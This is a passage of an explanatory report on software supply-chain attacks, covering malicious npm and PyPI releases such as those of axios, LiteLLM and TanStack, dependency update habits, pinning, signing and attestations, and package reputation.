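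Downloads of the malicious version are a more useful measure. PyPI counted more than 119,000 for LiteLLM, about three times the figure InfoQ gave. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installs at the time fetched the latest version automatically. But download counts can overstate how many people or machines were affected, because a build server may download the same package again for every run, and security researchers download malicious packages to study them.

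Installing a malicious version does not always lead to theft. Datadog found that the Windows malware delivered through axios was set to run at each login but never started its remote control functions. The Linux version sent a list of the victim's files and then crashed if it was running in a container or on a typical build server. The Windows machines were still at risk because the attacker could have fixed the malware later.

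Huntress came closer to counting infected machines. It saw at least 135 of its customers' machines contact the axios attacker's server, but it couldn't see machines outside its customer base. Particle News' *Hijacked axios maintainer account pushed malicious npm releases that dropped cross-platform RAT* cites a Wiz estimate that the malware ran in about 3% of affected environments. An "environment" in such figures can be a company's whole cloud account, which may be counted even if only one machine in it was infected.

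Few victims have identified themselves publicly, and the harm they describe varies widely. Trust Wallet's customers lost money. OpenAI replaced a certificate that had probably not been stolen. Schneider reports that Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, replaced many tokens on the day of the TanStack attack but missed one. The attackers used that token to get into the company's repositories and then demanded a ransom. Other victims may not know they were affected, or may have kept quiet, so the confirmed cases are a minimum.

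Many of these numbers come from security companies that sell protection against the attacks they count. Their figures also depend on who their customers are. When Trend Micro published its September report, it had not detected Shai-Hulud on any customer's systems, though other researchers were finding the worm in well over a hundred packages.

Counts of "malicious packages" can be even more misleading. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes npm packages that somebody generated automatically to collect cryptocurrency rewards. These packages were spam, and counting them with packages that steal passwords greatly overstates the danger to people who install software.

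### How often attacks happen, and who finds them

Attacks on established packages used to be occasional. The attacks described here occurred in nine of the fifteen months from August 2025 to October 2026. Three attacks in August and September 2025 together affected more than 500 npm packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025). Part of the increase may be due to closer monitoring, but worms have also made it easier to compromise many packages at once.

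People usually discover malicious code in a popular package within hours, because thousands of machines soon install it. In obscure packages it can go unnoticed for years. Toda and Mori cite a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes the MALFEX campaign's eight npm packages, which date back as far as August 2023. The known cases probably understate the average time to discovery, because they exclude attacks that nobody has found yet.

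People outside both the project and the registry have usually been the first to notice an attack. Users and independent programmers reported the Nx attack and the first Shai-Hulud wave, and security companies were the first to detect the second wave and the axios attack. PyPI received 13 reports from users about LiteLLM.

The malicious releases of LiteLLM and axios spent much of their time online after someone had noticed them. PyPI received the first report about LiteLLM 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and took another 1 hour 12 minutes to block the package. The axios malware was online for three hours, nearly all of them after Socket's scanner had flagged it.

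## Does anyone read dependency updates before accepting them?

The survey of Rust developers in *Trusting code in the wild* suggested that few people read dependency updates before accepting them. Much of the code in updates also hasn't been read by any of the package's own developers except the one who wrote it. Tools often install new releases in projects within hours, so a malicious version can do damage before anyone removes it. Refusing updates isn't safe either, because old versions have known flaws that attackers can use.

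### How a new release gets in

A JavaScript project lists its direct dependencies in package.json, with a rule for which versions of each it accepts. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) explains the notation. Version numbers have three parts. By convention, the first changes when a release may break existing code, the second when it adds features, and the third when it only fixes bugs. The rule `^1.2.0` accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0, while `~1.2.0` stops before 1.3.0. A plain `1.2.0` accepts only that version, which is called pinning. A rule that accepts later versions is called floating, and `npm install` writes the `^` kind by default.

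Nothing forces a publisher to number releases honestly. An attacker who numbers a malicious release as a bug fix, such as 1.2.1, gets it into every project that accepts bug fixes automatically and resolves its dependencies afresh.

A lockfile stops this until somebody regenerates it. Many projects leave that job to an update bot, a program that watches for new releases and proposes them. The best known are GitHub's Dependabot and its rival Renovate. A release typically passes through these steps:

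1. The bot checks the registry on a schedule and finds a newer version.
2. It opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project. The change itself is usually a new version number and some new lockfile entries. The developer may also see release notes, but has to look elsewhere for the package's code.
3. The project's build server installs the new version and runs the project's tests.
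4. If the tests pass, a developer merges the proposal, or another program does so automatically.

The tests show whether the update breaks the project. Malware that leaves the package working, as in the axios attack, will pass them. Testing the update also requires installing it, so malicious code may run on the build server before anyone has decided whether to accept the update.

### How quickly developers accept the proposals

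*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) studied Dependabot in 1,823 active GitHub projects. Of the configurations examined, 56.2% set the bot to check for new versions every day. Developers merged about 70% of its more than 500,000 routine proposals, and the median time to merge was about four hours.

Third-party software merged 8.17% of the proposals automatically. GitHub had refused to build automatic merging into Dependabot because it could let malicious dependencies spread without a maintainer's supervision. Some developers wanted it anyway, and three of the 27 projects that explained why they had dropped Dependabot complained that it was missing.

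About 85% of the developers who answered the survey agreed that they respond quickly when a proposal can be merged safely, and one wrote that, thanks to tests, "99.99% of PRs are merged automatically". A quick merge doesn't prove that nobody read the code, but the median project in the study by He and colleagues had received 204 proposals. The study included only projects that had merged at least ten, so its figures leave out people who tried the bot and ignored it.

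More recent figures from two scientific software communities are similar. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) reports that nf-core developers merged 98.46% of Renovate's proposals and 96.93% of those from people. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Galaxy developers merged 68.61% of Dependabot's proposals, typically within eight hours.

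Many projects don't use update bots, though. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found a Dependabot configuration in 1,529 of 9,165 popular repositories. The others may use Renovate or update by hand.

Developers who do look at an update often skim it or read the maintainer's list of changes. Several respondents in *Trusting code in the wild* said they took more care when adding a package than when updating one. That habit leaves them more exposed to attacks like the one on axios, which reached people through a package they had chosen long before. Others said they relied on the Rust community to catch problems, which works only if enough of its members read the code.

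### How much code had a second reader upstream

A developer who doesn't read an update might hope that the package's maintainers check one another's work. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) measured how often this happens. They took up to ten recent updates of each of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in four registries, traced the changed lines back to the package's source repository, and looked for signs that someone other than the author had approved them.

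| Registry | Median share of changed code reviewed | Updates fully reviewed | Updates with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 52.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% |
| crates.io (Rust) | 42.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 31.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 5.9% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| All four | 27.2% | 11.0% | 36.5% |

Maintainers often reviewed outsiders' contributions but not their own. The npm figure may be too low, because many npm packages contain JavaScript generated from other source code, and the method could not trace those files.

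The method was generous in other respects. It counted a change as reviewed if one account proposed it and another merged it, though merging a change doesn't show that the second person read it.

Imtiaz and Williams also found that 20.1% of updates contained at least one file missing from the source repository. Most of these files seemed innocent, such as compiled code. But someone who reads the repository may not have read everything the registry delivers. An attacker with a stolen publishing token can upload code that was never in the repository, even if the project reviews every change.

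### What reading everything would take

Reading every update for a year takes the number of dependencies, times the releases each one publishes that year, times the minutes needed to read each release.

GitHub projects have a median of 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies, according to He, Vasilescu and Kästner, who counted only packages that the finished software needs. This example uses a project with those medians and assumes that each dependency publishes six releases a year. The median update measured by Imtiaz and Williams changed 51 lines, which would take about six minutes to read at 500 lines an hour.

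| Dependencies | Releases a year, each | Minutes per release | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161, finished software only | 6 | 6 | 97 |
| 871, including development tools | 6 | 6 | 523 |
| 871, including development tools | 6 | 15 | 1,307 |

The second row, which also uses medians, adds the packages developers use to build and test the software. This row is more relevant to malware, since an attacker who wants a programmer's keys does not care whether the package ends up in the finished product.

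Six minutes is also too low, because a few very large updates would pull the average well above the median, and judging a change usually means reading some of the surrounding code. At 15 minutes per release, one person would spend about two-thirds of a working year reading updates for a single project. Thousands of other projects with the same dependencies would have to repeat the work.

### The danger of updating late

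Updating slowly gives other people time to discover malware, but it also leaves known flaws in place. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) followed 832 flaws in Java packages from the fix to its adoption by other projects. For about 82% of the flaws with a complete timeline, a fixed version was available before the flaw appeared in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list. Yet 85.3% of the 1,677 adoptions they observed came after that listing, when attackers could read about the flaw too.

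Projects that had set up Dependabot to propose routine updates adopted the fix a median of 10.4 days after its release, compared with 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot. Only 8.5% of adoptions came from projects with routine updates switched on at the time.

Developers who wanted to take security fixes promptly and leave other updates for later could not rely on the descriptions, because 43% of the fixes did not mention a vulnerability or link to anything that did. Most projects got the fix by accident, as part of a routine update. In a sample of the proposals and discussions linked to adoptions, only 7.0% mentioned the vulnerability.

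Part of the difference between 10 and 110 days may reflect the kind of project that installs a bot. Mirhosseini and Parnin's older comparison of 7,470 JavaScript projects, *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, provides evidence of this. Projects that used a bot called Greenkeeper upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects with no such tool, and their average lag was 85 days instead of 114. But projects that only displayed a badge showing whether their dependencies were current upgraded 1.4 times as often. The 613 npm projects in which He and colleagues measured delays had already cut their average lag from 74 days to 49 in the three months before they adopted Dependabot, and it fell to 25 in the three months after.

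Greenkeeper's users merged only about a third of its proposals, and they reversed upgrades more often than projects without a tool did. They had some reason to be reluctant, since 24% of the proposals failed the project's automatic build. Developers in the accompanying survey worried most about updates breaking their software, which was a reason to delay updates long before malware was.

Malicious updates are rarer than ordinary flaws but do immediate harm, whereas many flaws are hard to exploit. Malicious versions of popular packages usually disappear within hours, while fixes can take months to arrive, so users can delay updates by a few days, for example with Dependabot's cooldown setting, without staying months behind.

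### Why pinning your own dependencies does little

Pinning a package to version 1.2.0 prevents a project from receiving a malicious 1.2.1, but a project can pin only its direct dependencies in package.json. The maintainers of those packages decide which versions of the transitive dependencies to accept, and on npm they mostly allow new releases automatically.

To measure the effect of pinning, He, Vasilescu and Kästner worked out what npm would have installed for 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other GitHub projects on five dates over a year, first as they were and then with every direct dependency pinned. Pinning reduced the median number of floating dependencies only from 65 to 60. It
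raised the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.1 to 2.7, assuming nobody updated the pinned versions by hand.

In large projects, pinning increased the number of floating dependencies. According to the study's statistical model, pinning multiplies that number by roughly e^(−0.519 + 0.084 ln n), where n is the total number of packages installed. This is a reduction of about 9% for the project with 161 dependencies and an increase of about 6% for one with 1,000. The change from reduction to increase comes at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects were at least that large.

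The increase comes from how npm handles conflicts. Suppose a project uses a parser and a web framework, and the framework also needs the parser. The project accepts parser versions from 1.2.0 and the framework accepts them from 1.3.0, so npm can install one recent copy for both. If the parser has three floating dependencies of its own, there are six floating links in all: two from the project, one from the framework and three from the parser.

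Now the project pins both packages, with the parser at 1.2.0. The framework can't use that version, so npm installs a second, newer copy of the parser. The project's two links no longer float, but each copy of the parser has three floating links and the framework has one, for a total of seven. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so pinning with them should have little effect on exposure and shouldn't increase it.

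He, Vasilescu and Kästner recommend a lockfile instead, because it also pins the versions of transitive dependencies. In their data, 44.21% of GitHub projects had one in the repository. But npm uses only the lockfile of the project being built, so a maintainer who has checked a set of dependencies can't pass those exact versions on to everyone who installs the package.

In a simulation, if the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages reviewed every update and pinned only their direct dependencies, the average reach of an attack on one of npm's 1,000 most influential packages fell by 30%. If they could also pass on their choices of transitive dependencies, it fell by 76%. These are best cases, because the simulation assumes that reviewers work instantly and recognise every malicious update.

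### Sharing the reading

If one trusted person has read a release, others may not need to. Two tools for Rust packages apply this idea. One of them, cargo-crev, lets programmers publish reviews and choose whose reviews to trust. *Cargo Ecosystem Dependency-Vulnerability Knowledge Graph Construction and Vulnerability Propagation Study* (2022) urged the Rust community to give cargo-crev more support.

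cargo-vet is designed for organisations. Mozilla's *Securing our Rust supply chain with cargo-vet* describes its use in the Firefox browser, which then had almost 400 outside crates. When a developer adds a new one, the tool checks whether someone has audited it and asks for an audit if not. Projects can publish their audits and import those of others. Google has published audits from its operating systems ChromeOS and Fuchsia, and *Cargo Sherlock* (2025) presents a tool that uses audits from Google, Mozilla and the Bytecode Alliance to help estimate how far a crate can be trusted.

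cargo-vet makes an audit a condition of adding code, whereas nobody has to consult a voluntary review. But there are exceptions. ChromeOS asks developers to seek help if they want to add roughly 10,000 or more lines of unaudited code, and may grant a temporary exemption so that the process doesn't hold them up. At Fuchsia, a recorded audit failure overrides any exemption for that crate.

Mozilla also uses "wildcard" audits, which approve whatever a named person publishes between two dates. One covers a Firefox audio crate from May 2019 to February 2026, on the grounds that its publisher wrote most of it and Mozilla developers wrote or reviewed the rest. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it approves versions that don't exist yet. If an attacker took over the publisher's account, the audit would presumably cover a malicious release too.

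Figures for the share of Rust code that these audits cover are hard to find, as are cases in which one stopped an attack. Crates.io had 92,231 packages when *Trusting code in the wild* collected its data, so a full audit of Firefox's 400 would have covered less than half a percent of them. It would have covered a larger share of the code in actual use, because projects tend to depend on the same popular crates.

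Software could do some of the reading. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) reports that automated audits of 16 crates confirmed 284 defects, between 3 and 61 in each. These were programming mistakes, whereas an attacker can design malicious code to look harmless to whatever is reading it, so the results don't establish how much malware such audits would catch.

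## Has signing worked?

Signing has worked well in Linux distributions, where one organisation runs the repository and every user's installer checks its signatures automatically. It has worked less well in public registries, where for years few authors signed their packages, many of the signatures were unusable, and hardly anyone checked them. Since 2023 npm and PyPI have offered an easier method, in which a project's automated build signs each release. This can expose a release that someone uploaded with a stolen password, if the installer checks for the build's signature. But attackers have also taken over builds and used them to publish malicious releases with valid signatures.

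### How a signature works, and how it fails

To sign files, an author first generates a pair of linked keys, one private and one public. The signing program computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed, and nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.

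The difficulty with signing is knowing who owns the key. As with a hash, an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the public key beside it. *GnuPG signatures on PyPI*, a discussion among Python developers, includes the argument that fetching an author's key from their PyPI account would prove no more than the registry's HTTPS connection already does, and would require much more complicated software.

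Schorlemmer and colleagues list eight ways signing can go wrong. An author may never create a signature, use a corrupted key, sign the wrong file or forget to publish the public key. Keys and some signatures expire, and owners revoke stolen keys. The user may not know where to find the key. An auditor who can't find a key can't tell whether the author never made one, never published it or put it somewhere unexpected.

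The meaning of a valid signature depends on who made it:

| Signer | Example | What a valid signature shows | Who can still get malicious code signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Maven Central (Java) | The holder of the author's key approved the file | Anyone who steals the key |
| Registry | npm's own key | The file is the one npm accepted | Anyone who can publish the package |
| Build system | Attestations on npm and PyPI | A certain workflow in a certain repository produced the file | Anyone who can alter the repository or the build |

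### PGP signatures on PyPI

For years, PyPI let authors upload signatures made with PGP, a widely used encryption and signing system. A participant in *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* recalled finding signatures on 4% of uploads in 2016, but had not checked how many were valid.

Almost nobody used the GPG signatures on PyPI packages. *PyPI and GPG Signatures* (Warsaw, 2016) quotes Donald Stufft, a PyPI administrator, who knew of only one tool that verified them: uscan, which people who package software for Debian use to fetch new releases. They had to enter each author's key by hand. In Stufft's experience, when verification failed, they often turned off the check or accepted whatever the new key was. Warsaw replied that a failure would make him look into the new key, and that the signatures were valuable to packagers who cared.

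PyPI removed signatures from its web pages in 2018 and, after an audit, stopped accepting new ones in May 2023. Stufft's *Removing PGP from PyPI* reports that package authors had uploaded about 50,000 signatures in three years, using 1,069 keys. About 30% of the keys were not on the major public key servers. Many of the others had expired or had no valid link to an identity. Only 36% of the keys could be meaningfully verified. Even if those keys had made all the signatures, verifiable signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period.

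A few people did lose something. The OpenStack cloud computing project, for example, wanted Linux packagers to be able to check that nobody had altered its files on PyPI. Another participant in the discussion said OpenStack had already arranged to publish its signatures elsewhere.

### What makes authors sign

Schorlemmer and colleagues compared four registries with different signing rules. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, while PyPI discouraged them. Docker Hub, which distributes ready-to-run bundles of software, had its own signing tool. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, had no policy. For packages with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023, the researchers measured what share of items had signatures and what share of those signatures were valid. The last column is the product of the two shares.

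| Registry | Signed in 2023 | Valid, of those signed | Validly signed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 97.1% | 72.9% | 71% |
| Docker Hub | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.01% |

An item is a file on Maven Central and PyPI, a version of a bundle on Docker Hub, and an individual change to a model on Hugging Face. Docker Hub's perfect score is partly a result of the method, because its tool doesn't let anyone upload a bad signature.

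Maven Central's score may be too harsh. The only problem with 15.0% of its signatures was that the key had expired by the time of the study. Most of these signatures were probably valid when made, since only 16.8% of the files whose keys eventually expired were signed after the expiry date. But a user who checks one today still gets a failure, and a newer version with an unexpired key was available in only about a quarter of cases.

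Registry rules seemed to affect signing more than news of attacks did. Signing on PyPI fell after the registry hid signatures in 2018. A 2019 break-in at Docker Hub forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but neither it nor the 2020 SolarWinds attack had a discernible effect on signing in any registry. The main obstacle was signing a package for the first time. Outside Maven Central, a release was about 40 times as likely as average to be signed if an earlier release of the same package had been.

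The evidence that individual rule changes increased signing is weaker than the evidence that requiring signatures did. Signing on Docker Hub rose after a 2019 update, but that update improved how the site displayed versions and security scans, which is only indirectly related to signing. The statistical test also found a change on Docker Hub after PyPI hid its signatures, but this was probably a coincidence. The gap between Maven Central, which requires signatures, and the other registries is too large to explain as coincidence.

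### Why signing works in Linux distributions

A Linux distribution is an operating system together with a large collection of software that the distribution's developers have selected and packaged. On Debian, one such distribution, a program called apt installs this software. Debian publishes lists of its packages with the hash of each one, then signs a file containing the hashes of those lists. apt verifies the signature using public keys that come with the operating system, then checks the lists against the signed file and each package against the lists. If any step fails, apt refuses the package by default.

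Debian needs only a few signing keys for tens of thousands of packages, and its users don't have to find a key or remember to run a check. Volunteers can run mirrors, which are servers with copies of the packages, but they can't alter a package without being detected.

Debian also controls what it signs. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Debian builds packages on its own machines from source code that its developers have signed. *PEP 458*, a discussion of a plan to sign PyPI's downloads, describes how Debian was phasing out packages that developers had built themselves. Debian also publishes its developers' keys so outsiders can verify who uploaded what.

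Public cases of attackers using a mirror to get altered packages past these checks are hard to find. This is consistent with the checks working, but attackers may have had easier targets. The signing system itself is an obvious target. In 2008 an intruder at Red Hat signed some altered OpenSSH packages, although the company said its update service had not delivered them to customers.

A distribution's signature also doesn't help if the distribution packages bad code. In 2024, Debian's development versions delivered the backdoored xz with valid signatures, because the backdoor was already in the release Debian had taken from the xz project.

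A public registry could copy the automatic check, and PEP 458 proposed something similar for PyPI. But because a public registry lets strangers publish, it could not easily copy the selection of software. If PyPI signed everything it accepted, users could detect a tampered mirror but would still install a malicious package uploaded in the normal way.

### Windows code signing

Windows also checks signatures automatically, but a developer can get a signing certificate without Microsoft approving the software. The developer buys the certificate from a certificate authority, which checks the buyer's identity. When someone opens a downloaded program, Windows can show the publisher's name instead of warning that the publisher is unknown. Microsoft relied on the same signatures for ActiveX, a system that let web pages install programs.

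Attackers can steal a certificate's private key or obtain a certificate in another company's name. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, used drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș, 2017) examined 325 signed malware samples and found valid signatures on 189. Some of the others had signatures copied from legitimate programs. The copied signatures didn't match the malware, but some antivirus products still treated files that had them as less suspicious.

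*Certified PUP* (Kotzias et al., 2015) gives a better idea of how common signed malware was. In a collection of about 356,000 samples, most of the signed ones were unwanted programs such as adware, and outright malware was seldom signed. Having to get a certificate therefore seems to have deterred some criminals, perhaps because of the cost or the identity check. But certificate authorities had revoked only 17% of the certificates used for malware. Revoking a stolen certificate can also cause trouble for the owner's customers, because the owner may have signed its own programs with the same certificate.

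Debian and Windows both check signatures automatically, so that can't explain the difference. Debian's signature means Debian chose to distribute the package, whereas a Windows certificate shows only who a certificate authority believed the developer to be.

### Trusted publishing and Sigstore

npm began offering build attestations in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). They remove the need for authors to look after keys. The process depends on a workflow, a file of instructions that GitHub or a similar service runs automatically to build and publish a project.

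1. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. This is trusted publishing.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a short-lived token that identifies the repository and workflow. The token follows a standard called OpenID Connect, or OIDC.
3. The registry compares the token with the maintainer's settings and, if they match, accepts the upload.
4. The workflow also presents its identity to Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for a temporary key, and the workflow uses that key to sign a provenance attestation. The attestation records which repository, workflow and version of the source code produced the package.
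5. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log, and the registry publishes the attestation with the package.

The last two steps are needed because users can't see the token. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) points out that PyPI can't share it with them, but anyone can verify a Sigstore signature.

With trusted publishing, a project no longer has to store a long-lived token, the kind of credential that attackers stole from Nx and LiteLLM. It also fixes several of PGP's problems. PyPI (2024) rejects any attestation it can't verify, so useless ones should not accumulate. PyPI also expects the signer to match the package's trusted publisher, so users don't have to work out whether an unfamiliar key belongs to the author. Sigstore notes that Python projects using trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool produce attestations by default.

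Sigstore makes signing dependent on a few large companies and services, which LWN, a Linux news site, lists as a drawback. In a reply carried by the newsletter PyCoders, the person who proposed to stop signing Python itself with PGP argues that volunteers already trust these companies with their GitHub accounts, and that professionals are better placed to protect long-lived keys.

### Adoption in 2026

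Solarin and colleagues found attestations on the latest release of only 2.0–6.6% of packages in npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, depending on the registry. Adoption looks much higher among actively maintained packages. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance for 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones among npm packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. PyPI (2025) counted more than 50,000 projects using trusted publishing, which accounted for over 20% of the files uploaded that year.

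Checking signatures lags behind signing. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* says that neither pip nor its rival uv verifies attestations during installation. The guide is undated, so this may have changed. npm users can verify attestations with a separate command, `npm audit signatures`.

Even an installer that verifies every attestation needs a rule for packages that have none. Refusing them all would block most of the registry. As a compromise, pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, added an optional "no-downgrade" rule in November 2025. It refuses a release that has weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had switched it on.

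### What pnpm's check catches

A stolen token lets an attacker upload a package directly, without the project's usual workflow, so the attestation may be missing. In 2024 attackers published two malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, through the project's own workflow and two more with an old token that nobody had revoked. Santos-Grueiro's replay of the rule flagged the second pair but did not count the first, which had come through the project's workflow.

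Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, with 41 malicious releases. The rule would have flagged 17 of them, including both malicious versions of axios. It would have missed the others because the packages had no earlier evidence to compare with. In a larger set of npm attacks since 2023, only 17.5% of the affected packages had such evidence. That share is uncertain because many of the packages come from a few large campaigns. Treating each campaign as one unit gives a range of 6.5% to 43.9%.

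Santos-Grueiro estimates that attackers could also have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding evidence. For 13 of them, an attestation from any repository the attacker controlled would have been enough, because pnpm checks whether provenance exists but not which repository it points to. In the axios case, the attacker controlled the maintainer's account and could have registered a different trusted publisher.

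The rule also blocks legitimate releases. It blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, and 14 of those failures came from one release, semver 6.3.1. The maintainers of semver, a package for comparing version numbers, had fixed a security flaw in version 7.5.2 and published that version with provenance. A month later, in July 2023, a maintainer applied the same fix to the older version 6 and published it by hand. pnpm reported a possible takeover because this release had weaker evidence than the one before it. Of the repositories using the rule, 994 exempt this version.

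Requiring the same signer every time is stricter, but a careless check produces more false alarms. The signer's name in a Sigstore certificate includes the branch or version tag the workflow ran from, which can change with each release. Checking the full name raised an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases. Leaving out the branch or tag reduced this to 13.9%.

### TanStack, May 2026

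TanStack, which publishes popular JavaScript tools for building websites, used trusted publishing. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the account Tanner Linsley wrote for the project on the day of the attack. Times are in UTC.

1. On 10 May the attacker made a copy of the TanStack Router repository on GitHub, known as a fork, and added about 30,000 lines of malicious JavaScript.
2. At about 10:49 the next morning the attacker proposed a change from that fork. TanStack had a workflow that measured the effect of each proposal on the size of its packages. It used a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which skips the approval GitHub normally requires for a newcomer's code. At 11:11 the attacker added the malicious code to the proposal, and the workflow ran it.
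3. The code put altered files into a cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded packages to speed up later builds. It stored them under the name that TanStack's release workflow would look for. By 11:31 the attacker had emptied the proposal and closed it.
4. At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files and ran them.
5. The malware searched the memory of the GitHub program running the build, found the OIDC token and used it to publish directly to npm at 19:20. A second accepted fix triggered the same sequence and another set of releases at 19:26.

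The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages without stealing an npm password or stored token. Both builds had failed their tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, but the malware published the malicious versions without it.

The person who wrote the size-checking workflow had tried to make it safe by giving it read-only permissions, but those permissions don't cover the cache, which the workflow shared with the release process. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports developers as saying that many organisations don't know GitHub shares caches this way.

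Each package also listed an extra dependency whose address appeared to be in TanStack's own repository, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of TanStack's security advisory. GitHub makes code from a fork available through the original repository's address, so npm fetched the attacker's code. The install script ran the malware and then failed by design. Because the dependency was optional, npm discarded it without an error and left no trace of it in the folder of installed packages.

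An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50. npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that others depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm to withdraw most of the versions. Linsley thought the project was lucky that the malware broke the tests, since the attack might otherwise have lasted hours longer.

### Were the attestations at fault?

The malicious packages had valid attestations naming the right repository, workflow and branch. Several reports said these met Build Level 3 of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a set of standards for building software. The SLSA project replied that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2.

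Level 2 requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep signing secrets away from the code being built. The TanStack attack depended on a shared cache and a token the malware could read, so a service that met Level 3 would have stopped it in that form.

This is a sound defence of the standard, but it does little to help someone who installed the packages. The attestation was accurate about where they were built, and a user who checked for the expected repository and workflow would have found both. GitHub's route to Level 3 also requires projects to use a shared workflow, so users would have to trust whoever controls it.

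SLSA suggests an alert for any package published during a failed build, which would have exposed this attack within minutes. The alert would miss an attack that didn't break the tests. An independent rebuild from the same source could still reveal the tampering if it didn't use the poisoned cache.

heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack removed the dangerous trigger, which GitHub had warned about for years, and turned off its caches. In June, GitHub changed its standard tool for downloading a repository's code so that it blocks the most common unsafe use of that trigger (GitHub, 2026). Workflows that fetch the code in other ways, or use other triggers, can still have the same flaw.

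### Later attacks with valid provenance

In August 2026 attackers published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a tool that generates code for web applications. All ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

An attack in September worked without exploiting a flaw in the build. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company CloudSEK into the npm package @dforge-core/dforge-mcp. Someone using the maintainer's GitHub account changed three lines of the release workflow so that any change to the main branch would start it. Fourteen minutes later they changed it again so that it could publish without a person present. The workflow then built and published a version containing GHAPPIER, a program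 that downloads other malware. That version was the package's latest for about 35 minutes.

CloudSEK said the release would pass npm's signature check. Level 3 would not have helped either, because the build service worked correctly and the source code it packaged was malicious. The attestation was of some use afterwards, because it is still in Sigstore's public log and identifies the exact change the attacker made.

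Attacks with valid provenance are still a minority. Among 4,229 malicious npm versions published between April 2023 and September 2026, Santos-Grueiro found 119 that came through the project's own trusted publisher. The 84 versions from the TanStack attack presumably make up most of them. Attackers may use this route more often as projects stop storing tokens, but the numbers are too small and too dependent on one attack to show a trend.

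### Which attacks a signature check can stop

Signatures are most useful against someone who can alter or upload a file but doesn't control the process that normally signs it. The table describes cases where the installer checks signatures automatically, rejects any package that fails, and is already set to require a particular signer or repository.

| What the attacker controls | Example | Would the check stop it? |
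|---|---|---|
| A mirror or network connection | An altered copy of a Debian package | Yes |
| A stored publishing token | The second pair of Ultralytics releases | Yes, if the package must have provenance |
| The maintainer's registry account | axios | Yes, unless the attacker can change which publisher the installer expects |
| The release build | TanStack | No |
| The source repository | GHAPPIER | No |
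| A new package of their own | A misspelt copy of a popular package | No, because the attacker can sign it too |

Few installers for public registries meet those conditions today. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, and checking the signer won't stop it unless the user already has a reason to trust one publisher over another.

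## Can reputation tell safe code from unsafe?

A good reputation makes it less likely that a package is malicious, but it can't show that the next release is safe. Reputation describes how an account, project or publisher has behaved, so it stops being a useful guide when someone else takes over that identity, or when the person behind it changes aims or has been hiding them. Reputation is most useful as a warning against obscure new programs, which are malicious far more often than established ones.

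### What developers look at

Mujahid, Abdalkareem and Shihab (2022), in *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?*, asked 118 heavy users of npm to rate 17 factors in choosing a package, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). One of the factors was stars, which GitHub users give a project to bookmark it or show approval. These were some of the average ratings:

| Factor | Average rating |
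|---|---|
| Documentation | 4.64 |
| Downloads | 4.30 |
| GitHub stars | 3.97 |
| Known vulnerabilities | 3.70 |
| Frequency of releases | 3.48 |
| Frequency of code changes | 3.33 |
| Number of contributors | 3.03 |

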